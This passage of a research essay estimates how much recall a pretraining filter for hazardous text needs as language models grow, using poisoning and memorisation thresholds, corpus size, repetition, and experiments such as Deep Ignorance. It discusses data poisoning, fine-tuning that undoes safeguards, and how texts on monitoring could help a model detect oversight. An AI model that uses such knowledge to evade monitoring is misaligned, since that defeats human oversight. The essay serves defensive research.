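### Does a disposition have an exposure threshold?

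An exposure threshold makes sense for a password, which a model either can or can't reproduce. A disposition, or tendency to behave in a certain way, develops more gradually, because a model already has some tendency before it sees any relevant text and each document can shift it slightly. In Graf and colleagues' experiments on brand preferences, the effect on the smallest model grew with the amount of poisoned text and showed no clear minimum dose. A researcher could still choose a cut-off and call it n\*, but leaving slightly fewer documents than n\* would be only slightly safer than leaving slightly more.

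A model's disposition may also depend on the balance between texts that encourage it and texts that discourage it. Suppose a corpus has 600 stories in which an AI behaves badly and 400 in which it behaves well, and the model's tendency to behave badly follows the proportion of bad stories. A filter that removes 90% of the bad stories leaves 60, or 13% of the remaining stories. In a corpus ten times larger with the same mix, the filter leaves 600 bad stories and 4,000 good ones, which is again 13%, so recall would not have to rise with model size. The developer could also reach 13% without a filter by adding 3,600 good stories to the original corpus.

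Graf and colleagues' results don't support this account, because the number of poisoned tokens predicted a model's preference better than their share of the text did, possibly because little else in the corpus concerned the same brands and could offset the poison. Tice and colleagues found that timing matters too. After fine-tuning, a model that had seen 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of its pretraining chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen about ten times as many spread throughout training.

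### Which content behaves like poison?

The poisoning experiments are most relevant to short, specific items that appear in nearly the same form each time, such as passwords, formulas or instructions copied from site to site. Developers usually remove exact duplicates, but shortened or reworded copies can survive. If a filter misses one version because of its wording, it may well miss the others. A fixed number of documents could plausibly be enough to teach such content to a model of any size, so the number of documents the filter misses matters more than their share of the corpus.

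When the steps of a procedure are scattered over many pages, a model probably needs more than 250 documents to learn it, unless the rest of the corpus already teaches most of it. Hazardous biology overlaps with textbook biology much as French does with English, so a large model might learn a lot about it from a few documents the filter missed, as the 8-billion-parameter model seems to have done with French, German, Spanish and Italian. A hazardous subject with little connection to permitted text would be more like Korean, where even the larger model could do little without the text that the researchers had removed.

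The analogy with poisoned documents is weakest for stories about badly behaved AI, because good examples elsewhere in the corpus can offset them. But Tice and colleagues point out that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when someone is monitoring it. Stories about well-behaved AI would not remove that knowledge, so a filter for those discussions might need very high recall even if a filter for stories about rogue AI did not.

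## How does the recall a filter needs depend on model size?

The recall a filter needs depends on how many hazardous documents the corpus holds and how many of them a model can see before it learns what they teach. If the corpus holds H hazardous documents and the filter has recall r, the filter removes rH of them and leaves (1 − r)H. The model doesn't learn the hazardous material as long as

(1 − r)H < n\*

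which is the same as

r > 1 − n\*/H

With 1,000 hazardous documents (H) and an exposure threshold (n\*) of 250, recall has to be above 75%. If H is no larger than n\*, the developer needs no filter. The highest miss rate the developer can allow is n\*/H. The miss rate is often easier to think about than recall, because raising recall from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement but means missing a tenth as many documents.

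As models get larger, H grows if they train on more text, and n\* may fall if they learn from fewer exposures.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains at 20 tokens per parameter, documents average 1,000 tokens, and one document in 100,000 is hazardous, a tenth of the prevalence in the earlier example. A model with N parameters then trains on 20N tokens, or N/50 documents, of which N/5,000,000 are hazardous.

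The table gives the recall needed under two assumptions about n\*. In the first, n\* is 250 at every model size, because 250 poisoned documents worked at every size Souly and colleagues tested. In the second, n\* is 250 at 13 billion parameters and is proportional to N^(−2/3). That exponent is implied by the recitation thresholds of Xu and colleagues, which fell from 64 exposures to 16 as models grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The figures only illustrate the formula, since the prevalence is invented and nobody has tested these thresholds at the larger sizes.

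| Parameters | Hazardous documents (H) | Recall needed if n\* stays at 250 | n\* if it falls with size | Recall needed if n\* falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 200 | none | 1,400 | none |
| 13 billion | 2,600 | 90.4% | 250 | 90.4% |
| 70 billion | 14,000 | 98.2% | 81 | 99.4% |
| 400 billion | 80,000 | 99.69% | 25 | 99.97% |
| 1 trillion | 200,000 | 99.875% | 14 | 99.993% |

If n\* is constant, the highest acceptable miss rate falls tenfold whenever the model grows tenfold. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list, with 98.21% recall, would be barely sufficient for the 70-billion-parameter model. For the trillion-parameter model, it would leave about 3,600 documents, 14 times the acceptable number.

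If n\* also falls, every tenfold increase in model size cuts the tolerable miss rate about 46-fold. This is probably too pessimistic for compute-optimal models. The slope leaves out any effect of dilution, because Xu and colleagues trained every model on the same corpus. Souly and colleagues enlarged the corpus along with the model. If the poisoning threshold had fallen at the same rate, their 600-million-parameter model would have needed almost eight times as many poisoned documents as their 13-billion-parameter one. But 250 documents were enough to poison both models and 100 were too few for either, so the thresholds differ by a factor of less than 2.5.

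The power law also cannot hold at every model size. Extrapolated from the 16 exposures that Xu and colleagues found at 8 billion parameters, it gives an n\* of 0.64 for a trillion-parameter model, which is impossible because a model needs at least one exposure. If n\* fell to 1, a single missed document would be enough for the model to learn the content, so only a perfect filter would work.

The constant threshold might be too high, because Souly and colleagues tested 100 and 250 documents but nothing in between. If the real n\* were just above 100, the trillion-parameter model would need about 99.95% recall instead of 99.875%. Prevalence matters even more. The same model would need 99.988% recall if one document in 10,000 were hazardous, and 98.75% if one in a million were. Underestimating prevalence tenfold causes as large an error in the required recall as underestimating model size tenfold.

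The formula also treats the number of missed documents as fixed, but it varies by chance. If the filter misses each document independently, a recall that leaves 250 on average will leave more than 250 about half the time. To be 99% sure of leaving fewer than 250, the developer would need to aim for an average of about 215. The margin has to be proportionally larger when n\* is small. Being 99% sure of leaving fewer than 14 means aiming for an average of about 7, which halves the allowable miss rate. If the misses cluster, as they often do, the count varies more and the margin has to be larger.

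### When the text runs out

H stops growing when the developer runs out of new text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens. Under the assumptions above, that much text would include 2 to 5 million hazardous documents, and the recall needed would level off between 99.988% and 99.995%. A compute-optimal model would need at least 10 trillion parameters to use all this text, so the limit does little yet to hold down the recall needed.

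For a single procedure, the limit may come much sooner. If only 300 documents on the web describe it and n\* stays at 250, the filter needs at most about 17% recall, however large the model. Once the corpus includes all 300, the required recall can rise only if n\* falls. If n\* fell to 14, it would be about 95%.

However, developers usually don't train on the whole web, but first apply quality filters, which remove spam and badly written pages rather than hazardous ones. According to Mohri and colleagues, a strict quality filter called DCLM-Baseline keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which leaves 3.8 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal model of 190 billion parameters would use all of them. A developer who wants to train a larger model must either repeat the text or loosen the quality filter, and loosening the filter gives the safety filter more documents to check.

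Looser quality filters may also suit larger models better. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared training on the best 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of documents. The strictest filter gave the best results at low compute, and looser ones overtook it as compute grew. This shift was much more gradual when the extra compute went into training models of a fixed size for longer.

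Mohri and colleagues went further and trained models without any quality filter. They took a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, while a 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do so. From further runs with up to 10 billion tokens and 7 billion parameters, Mohri and colleagues predict that the full 240-trillion-token archive could become the best choice at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. By their approximation for compute, that is about 8,000 times what a compute-optimal trillion-parameter model needs. The prediction is a very long extrapolation from small samples that the models trained on many times.

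If developers dropped their quality filters, the safety filter would have about 60 times as much text to check as in DCLM-Baseline. H would not necessarily grow 60-fold, because most of the extra pages might be spam. Estimating its growth would require measuring how common hazardous text is among the pages that quality filters remove.

A larger model may also learn from documents that are useless to a smaller one. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order to their sample. The scrambled pages made the 15-million-parameter model worse but improved the 330-million-parameter one, except when they outnumbered the originals eight to one. The researchers suggest that a model can still learn from a scrambled sentence about France and Paris that the two words are connected. If this holds for hazardous text, a garbled or partly deleted page might count towards H for a large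 model and not for a small one, so H could grow with model size even with the same corpus.

### Repeats, copies and paraphrases

A developer who runs out of text can train on the same text again. If the model goes through the corpus e times, each missed document gives it e exposures, and the condition becomes

r > 1 − n\*/(eH)

where H now counts distinct documents. To train a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, a developer would have to go through DCLM-Baseline about 5.3 times. The corpus would hold 38,000 hazardous documents instead of 200,000, but the total number of exposures would still be 200,000 and the recall needed would still be 99.875%. The filter could leave only about 47 documents, because the model would see each of them about five times.

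When a developer runs out of text and repeats what is left to make up the difference, the recall the filter needs therefore falls only if repeats teach less than new documents do. The earlier experiments on restating facts suggest that repeats do teach less about using a fact, but this may not be true for reciting one.

Developers have good reasons to repeat text. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, trained models of 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens. Ten passes over a tenth of the text gave a benchmark score of 0.489, compared with 0.550 for a single pass over all of it. Doubling the weight decay, a penalty that keeps the model's weights small, raised the ten-pass score to 0.523. With this adjustment, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over a corpus ten times larger with a looser quality filter. After ten passes, two documents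 the filter missed would give a model 20 exposures, enough to cross a threshold of 14.

Filtering causes some repetition if the developer repeats the remaining documents to make up for the removed text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on each remaining document about 1.09 times on average, if the removed documents were of typical length. That is too little repetition to matter, but a developer who removed half the corpus to raise recall, and made up for it the same way, would double the exposures from every document the filter missed.

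Training on several copies of a document has the same effect as repeated passes over it. Many developers remove duplicates only within separate chunks of the corpus, because comparing every document with every other takes too much work, so copies in different chunks survive. Fang and colleagues found many duplicates in DCLM-Baseline for this reason, and found that quality filtering favours documents that have many copies. A classifier gives identical copies the same score, so it removes all of them or none, and missing a page with seven copies exposes the model to it seven times.

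Removing duplicates from the whole corpus would reduce those seven exposures to one. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which deduplication substantially reduced memorisation without making models worse. But it could make models less capable if the corpus is like DCLM-Baseline, where pages with many copies tend to be better. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on samples of DCLM-Baseline. The model trained on a sample of the fully deduplicated corpus scored 41.7 on their benchmarks, and the one trained on a plain random sample scored 44.4. They propose choosing how many copies of each document to include, with more copies of the best ones. A safety filter would need higher recall on the documents that such a scheme repeats most.

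Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages to get more training text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on web data that included rephrased versions, question-and-answer versions and English translations of foreign pages. The developers repeated the best pages and the synthetic ones for several passes, and left out the large pools of medium-quality pages. If a safety filter misses a hazardous page before this rewriting, the model may see it in several different wordings, which probably teaches it more than exact repeats would. A translation could also get around the language barrier that Gaber and colleagues found. The developer could run the filter again on the rewritten text, but if the filter missed the page because of its subject, it may well miss the new versions too.

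### A threshold for each fact

The worked example assumes that every hazardous document teaches the same thing. If the documents are spread evenly over F separate facts, with one fact in each, the model gets (1 − r)H/F exposures to each fact, and the condition becomes

r > 1 − Fn\*/H

At a trillion parameters, the unfiltered corpus contains 200,000 hazardous documents, which give 200 exposures to each of 1,000 facts. A filter with 98% recall leaves 4,000 documents, or 4 exposures per fact. If n\* is 250, the developer doesn't need a filter, because even 200 exposures are too few. If n\* is 14, the developer needs about 93% recall. If it is 2 or 3, as Xu and colleagues suggested for recitation at 70 billion parameters, 98% recall is inadequate.

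Documents are rarely spread evenly across facts. If the number of documents about each fact is proportional to 1/k, where k is the fact's rank, the 4,000 missed documents include about 534 on the most common fact, 267 on the next and 178 on the third. The model then learns two of the 1,000 facts if n\* is 250, and 38 if n\* is 14. To keep it from learning any of them when n\* is 250, the developer needs about 99.06% recall, which is higher than for an even spread but lower than the 99.875% needed when all the documents teach the same fact.

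Longer documents make the developer's task harder because each one can state more facts. If each of the 4,000 documents states ten of the facts instead of one, and the facts are spread evenly, the model gets 40 exposures to each fact.

### What recall does to the critical width

In the toy model of Huang and colleagues, the critical width at which a network can keep a rare feature depends on the feature's utility, which is its frequency π_r times its strength λ_r. A filter with recall r reduces the frequency but not the strength, so the utility falls from π_r λ_r to (1 − r)π_r λ_r.

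If the utilities of common features fall as 1/j², filtering with recall r multiplies the critical width by 1/√(1 − r). With 99% recall, the filtered feature's utility falls a hundredfold and the critical width grows tenfold. The table shows this for the earlier feature, which has strength 1 and appears in one example in 10,000, and also for utilities that fall as 1/j.

| Recall | Utility after filtering | Critical width if utilities fall as 1/j² | Critical width if utilities fall as 1/j |
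|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 0.00001 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.0000001 | 3,162 | 10,000,000 |

A fixed recall below 100% therefore delays learning but doesn't prevent it, because a wide enough network can still keep the feature. To stop a network of width N from keeping it, a filter needs recall above 1 − 1/(N²π_r λ_r). For this feature, that threshold is 99% at a width of 1,000 and 99.94% at 4,096, the width of the largest language model that Huang and colleagues trained.

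In the language models in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, widening from 1,024 to 4,096 raised the number of parameters about 13-fold, from 371 million to 4.7 billion, which is a little less than the square of the change in width (16-fold). Ten times the width therefore means up to a hundred times the parameters, so 99% recall delays learning until the model is up to a hundred times larger. The worked example gives the same delay when n\* stays at 250. Without a filter, the corpus reaches 250 hazardous documents when the model has 1.25 billion parameters, and with 99% recall it reaches 250 residual documents at 125 billion. This agreement depends on the assumption that the utilities fall as 1/j². If they fell as 1/j, 99% recall would delay learning until the model was up to ten thousand times larger.

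In the toy model, only a feature's share of the data matters, but the required recall still rises with model size because a wider network can hold features that make up a smaller share. A network wide enough to hold a feature must also encounter it enough times in training to learn it. A filter can therefore succeed either by raising the critical width above the model's width or by keeping the number of exposures below n\*, so the developer needs only the lower of the two recall figures.

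### How much text developers use now

All the figures that depend on compute-optimal training would change if developers trained at a different ratio of tokens to parameters, and many do. Most large models released this year are also mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, the *active* ones, for any one token. A model may have 1.6 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active ones. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter came from models that use all their parameters for every token, so it is unclear whether to apply it to the total or the active count.

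The table uses the total, since that is closer to how much a model can store. The figures come from four reports. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger model, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash, and gives the amount of training text in its abstract. The others are Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of open models. The last column gives the formula's result for n\* = 250 and the same invented prevalence and document length as before.

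| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | 20 | 99.92% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 36 | 99.88% |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 99.85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | over 32 trillion | 113 | 99.92% |
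| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 208 | 99.90% |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 385 | 99.75% |
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 1,667 | 99.75% |

Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro is near the compute-optimal ratio. The amount of training text varies about threefold across these models, while model size varies more than 250-fold, and Nvidia trained its smaller model on more text than its larger one. If n\* is constant, these developers need nearly the same recall for every model. The smallest needs 99.75%, whereas a compute-optimal model of 6 billion parameters would need only about 79%. It would be a mistake to accept a weaker filter for a small model because of its size if it trained on as much text as a large one.

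This assumes that 250 documents would still be enough at such high ratios of tokens to parameters, but Souly and colleagues tested only about 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. Their experiments could have missed a moderate effect in which clean text dilutes hazardous documents with an exponent of 0.3. In that case, a model trained like Trinity Nano would have an n\* of about 940 and need about 99.06% recall. The prevalence of hazardous documents could also be quite different from one in 100,000, because much of the training text consists of code, repeated passes and synthetic rewrites.

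When two models train on the same amount of text, any difference in the recall they need must come from n\*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did significantly better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tests of knowledge, which *DeepSeek-V4* attributes to larger models retaining more of what they see in pretraining. Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters, so by the slope from Xu and colleagues it would need about a third as many exposures. If Flash had an n\* of 250 and needed 99.92% recall, Pro would have an n\* of about 79 and need 99.975%. The test scores are consistent with Pro having a lower n\*, but we can't use them to estimate the size of the difference without knowing how often each fact appeared in the training data.

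## What recall do current filters reach, and how can it be verified?

The recent large models in the last section need a filter with recall between 99.75% and 99.92%, assuming that 250 documents are enough to teach a model a hazardous item and that one document in 100,000 is hazardous. The best-documented filter, which O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance*, has a measured recall of about 98%, but that figure covers only the first of its two stages and only some kinds of text.

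### A keyword list, then a classifier

The first stage flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which takes only a text search. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to pick out specialist terms from 15,231 biology papers and check each one again for relevance. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The 15,231 papers came from a collection of unwanted material that goes with WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge related to dangerous capabilities.

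In the second stage, a classifier scores each flagged document in chunks, and the filter removes the document if any chunk scores above the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues made the classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents.

With its threshold at 0.5, the classifier put back most of the documents the list flagged. The share removed fell from 8.42% to 0.94% in the main phase of pretraining, and from 9.36% to 2.02% in the annealing phase.

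Running both stages on all the text took 0.83% of the compute needed to train the model. Generating synthetic documents to train the classifier took about half of that, and running the classifier over the corpus took about 0.25%. In their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier only in the annealing phase, which reduced the total to 0.61%.

Filtering should take a smaller share of compute for larger models. The compute needed for filtering grows with the number of tokens, whereas the compute needed for training grows with the number of tokens times the number of parameters. For a model with ten times as many parameters, running the same classifier would take about a tenth of the share, so the developer could use a much better classifier.

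### Which documents the 98% covers

O'Brien and colleagues published recall (98.21%) and precision (44.02%) for the keyword list, but neither figure for the classifier. The classifier can only put back documents the list has flagged, so the combined recall can't be higher than the list's and is probably lower.

The hazardous part of the test set contained 2,444 papers on the unwanted subject, 7,338 versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and 1,027 web pages that another language model had judged to be on the subject. That second model only judged pages that the keyword list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. Including these pages therefore raised the measured recall from 98.02% of 9,782 documents to 98.21% of 10,809, with about 194 misses in both cases.

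The 98% is therefore the list's recall on scientific papers like the ones its terms came from, and on rewrites of such papers. Sampling error is small. The miss rate on this kind of text is probably between 1.4% and 2.5%, even if we count each paper and its rewrites as a single document. But the test doesn't show how many forum posts, plain-language explanations or foreign-language pages the list would miss.

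The web pages do give a rough idea of how common the subject is. The language model judged 11% of about 75,000 flagged pages to be on the unwanted subject. If those pages were typical, the list removed about 34.5 million documents from a corpus of 410 million, and about 3.9 million of those removed were on the subject. At 98% recall, another 80,000 documents on the subject would have stayed in the corpus. The subject would then make up about 1% of all documents, a thousand times the prevalence of one in 100,000 assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues were filtering a broad proxy domain, and hazardous text is probably much rarer.

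### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with the biology questions in WMDP, each of which has four possible answers. Some of these questions are easy to answer without knowing any biology, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, which left 868. They also ran a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model doesn't see the options and the researchers check which one it gives the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both tests. The last column of the table is the average of four tests of general ability.

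| Filter in main phase | Filter in annealing phase | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

On the cloze test, all the filtered models scored close to chance. On the multiple-choice test, their margin over guessing was between a third and a half smaller than the unfiltered model's. The filtered models differ by less than three points, which could easily be noise with about 900 questions and one model per row. The table therefore can't show whether filters with higher recall kept out more knowledge.

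The unfiltered model also had little knowledge for filtering to remove. It scored 43% on the multiple-choice test, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size trained on far more text. A model trained for longer might learn more from the documents that the filter missed. However, the filtered models scored near chance on the cloze test even though about 80,000 documents on the subject may have remained. Those documents were spread over a whole field, unlike the 250 poisoned documents in the earlier experiments.

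O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's unwanted collection. They made two passes, a total of 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier work had usually undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled it, but had no effect on the filtered models.

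Fine-tuning on 24,453 papers had little effect, but this may understate the harm that a few missed documents could do in pretraining. The learning rate was a fifteenth of the peak rate in pretraining, and in the poisoning experiments the learning rate changed the number of examples needed several-fold. The filtered models could also use hazardous information when the prompt contained it, and no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps takes little compute. They expect collecting good data to be an attacker's main difficulty, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

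### The best classifier made the worst filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic compared six kinds of classifier, including a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions on what to flag, a simple model based on pairs of words, and a list of names that call for extra caution. Another classifier compared how well two models, one of them specialised in harmful text, predicted a document. If the specialised model does much better, the document is probably harmful.

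They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude write some. It answered harmless science questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. If P is precision and R is recall, the F1 score is

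F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score of 0.94 is compatible with any recall from 89% (if precision is 100%) to 100%. Chen and colleagues didn't report recall separately, so we can't tell how many documents their classifiers missed, even on the synthetic test.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the entire pretraining corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the small model. Combining the small model with the list of names gave no consistent improvement. Adding Claude as a second stage made the filter worse, and a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. A good score on a convenient test set may therefore be weak evidence of recall on the corpus itself.

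With the small classifier alone, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points), which removes a third of the margin over guessing and is similar to the smaller reductions in the table above. They found no significant loss on tests of prose, code, science or general knowledge, though the results for maths were noisier. They also read samples of the flagged documents and found the material they wanted to remove. This checks the classifier's precision but can't reveal what it missed.

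Developers of commercial models have said even less. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexual content and personal data among the things its developers filtered, and leaves harm-specific detection for future models.

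### How many known documents a test needs

Suppose a developer has n hazardous documents that it found without using the filter, and the filter catches all of them. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of this happening is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

With 300 documents and no misses, the developer can claim 99% recall. The table shows how many documents would be needed to support other recall claims, including the 99.993% that a trillion-parameter model needed in the worked example where n\* fell with size.

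| Recall to demonstrate | Documents needed if the filter misses none | Documents needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 150 | 240 |
| 99% | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 99.993% | 43,000 | 68,000 |

A filter that only just meets the target will usually fail such a test. If its recall is exactly 99.9%, it will miss three of 3,000 documents on average and has a 5% chance of missing none. To have a 95% chance of missing none, its miss rate would have to be almost 60 times lower than the 0.1% the developer wants to demonstrate.

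The 3,000 hazardous documents needed to demonstrate 99.9% recall would be hard to collect. If one document in 100,000 is hazardous, a corpus of 300 million documents contains only 3,000. A collection of hazardous documents is also dangerous in itself. The sample would have to reflect the variety of hazardous text on the web, because 3,000 scientific papers would demonstrate 99.9% recall only on scientific papers.

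### Searching the text that the filter kept

A developer might instead take a random sample of the documents that the filter kept and look for hazardous ones. If one document in 100,000 is hazardous, a million documents contain ten hazardous ones, and a filter with 90% recall removes nine of them. A reviewer who read a million of the remaining documents would find one hazardous document on average, and would have a 37% chance of finding none.

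If the reviewer found none, then by the rule above the filter could still have missed up to three hazardous documents per million. It removed nine per million, so its recall could be as low as 75%. To demonstrate 99.9% recall, the reviewer would have to read 300 million documents without finding a hazardous one, which is almost three quarters of the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used.

A language model could read the documents, but its false alarms would outnumber its real finds. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, people would have to check about 1,000 false alarms per million documents to find the one hazardous document.

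Sampling documents that the classifier scored just below the threshold is more efficient, because hazardous documents are more common there. The equivalent for a keyword list would be sampling documents that contain exactly one of the terms. This finds near misses, but a hazardous document that the classifier doesn't recognise at all gets a very low score and is as hard to find as before.

It is much easier to sample the documents that a classifier has flagged, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) did. The classifier rated 4.7% of documents as harmful, and the researchers added written reflections to these instead of removing them. An audit of 975 documents that the classifier had rated as severe confirmed 2.7% as severe and found that 61% were harmless, including domain registration records, source code and spam. As the researchers point out, the audit measured precision, not how many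 harmful documents the classifier missed, because it sampled only flagged documents.

### Using two filters to check each other

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer can do the same with two filters. If filter A finds a hazardous documents, filter B finds b, and m documents are in both groups, the estimated total is

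H = ab/m

and the estimated recall of filter A is m/b, the share of B's finds that A also caught. If A finds 900 documents, B finds 800 and 720 are in both, the estimated total is 1,000. A has 90% recall, B has 80%, and together they miss 20. People would first have to discard the harmless documents from each group, which is a lot of work if precision is low.

The method assumes that the filters are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to find a document because A found it. Filters usually break this assumption because the same documents are easy for both. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 documents are scientific papers, of which A finds 99% and B finds 95%, and the other 200 are in slang, of which each finds 10%. The results would be:

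| | Estimated from the overlap | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents in the corpus | 840 | 1,000 |
| Recall of filter A | 97% | 81% |
| Documents that both filters miss | 2 | 162 |

The estimate of how much hazardous content remains is close to zero because the filters miss the same documents. Using very different methods, such as a word list and a comparison of two models' predictions, should reduce this error but may not remove it. Chen and colleagues found that the list of names added nothing to their classifier, and suggested that the classifier was already catching most of what the list would find. This would suggest high recall if the list covered every kind of hazardous document, but they designed it to cover only some.

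A developer can also skip measuring recall and test what the model has learned. This measures what the developer cares about, but only after a training run, which took about 15,600 GPU-hours for each of O'Brien and colleagues' models. A small trial model would take less compute. But if larger models learn from fewer exposures, the full-sized model could learn from hazardous documents the filter missed even if the small one did not.

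### What a lower threshold costs

Developers can't easily measure recall, so they tend to set a low threshold and accept the loss of harmless text. If only 11% of the pages flagged by O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list were on the unwanted subject, about 30 million of the 34.5 million documents it removed were harmless. The filtering did little damage to general ability, lowering the average score on the four tests by at most about half a point. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, the model with the strictest filter scored 43.2%, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered model.

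Tice and colleagues also chose recall over precision for their list of blocked terms, and their models did about as well on general tests as the unfiltered one. But they considered the filter too crude for a commercial model. Rathi and Radford's example of French in English pages suggests that a filter applied to individual tokens would lose less harmless text at the same recall.

The losses are mostly in subjects close to the hazardous one. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, they mainly damaged the model's chemistry and biology. None of these experiments measured how much harmless text a filter has to remove to get from 98% recall to 99.9%. The last few hazardous documents look most like harmless text, so the amount of harmless text removed probably rises steeply.

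### Quality filters can loosen when hazard filters can't

The earlier finding by Mohri and colleagues that large enough models do better on unfiltered web text may be only a weak reason to remove less, because the crossover came later for larger amounts of text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the raw text overtook a standard filtered version after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten passes over 10 billion. For the full web archive, they expect the crossover at about 2,000 times the compute they estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. They cite a forecast that runs will reach a tenth of that crossover compute by 2030.

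All five filters that Mohri and colleagues tested were quality filters, meant to improve the model. Spam that such a filter misses wastes some training, but very little if the model is large enough. A hazard filter removes text because a model would learn something from it. The ability that lets larger models tolerate looser quality filters may also help them learn from the hazardous pages that a filter misses. Mohri and colleagues measured average loss and general ability, and neither would change noticeably if a model learned one dangerous procedure.

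They also checked whether wrong information on the web might confuse a model. For questions in four subjects, they searched for web pages on the topic and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. For college biology, they found an average of 2.67 supporting pages and 0.17 contradicting ones per question. In the other three subjects, supporting pages were also at least 12 times as common as contradicting ones. If hazardous text resembles ordinary science in this respect, contradictions between authors would be too rare to make it much harder to learn from.

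Loosening the quality filter would change the kind of text the hazard filter checks, as well as the amount. In the raw web text that Mohri and colleagues used, only 28% of the tokens passed a filter for English. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from scientific papers and used it on English pages that had already passed a quality filter. Most raw web text would be in other languages, where the list's recall is unknown. Raw web text would also contain far more of the spam and registration records that the classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* wrongly labeled as harmful, so the hazard filter would discard more harmless pages.

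## Do experiments show filtering getting weaker or stronger as models grow?

A developer who can't measure a filter's recall can still train filtered and unfiltered models of several sizes and compare what they learned. Rathi and Radford did this and found that filtering had more effect on larger models. This can be true even if larger models learn more from the documents a filter misses, because the measure compares each filtered model with unfiltered models. A large filtered model can be further behind its unfiltered counterpart than a small one is and still know more about the unwanted subject than the small filtered model does.

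### Three ways to hide medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, at the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. They used FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, because even their largest models did badly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text. At each size, they trained one model on the full corpus and the others on text with medical content filtered out in one of three ways.

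Document filtering removed the 18% of documents that a classifier flagged as medical. According to the token labels, only about half the tokens in those documents were medical, so the filter discarded roughly as much harmless text as medical text. It also left medical tokens in many of the remaining documents, because 77% of all documents contained at least one.

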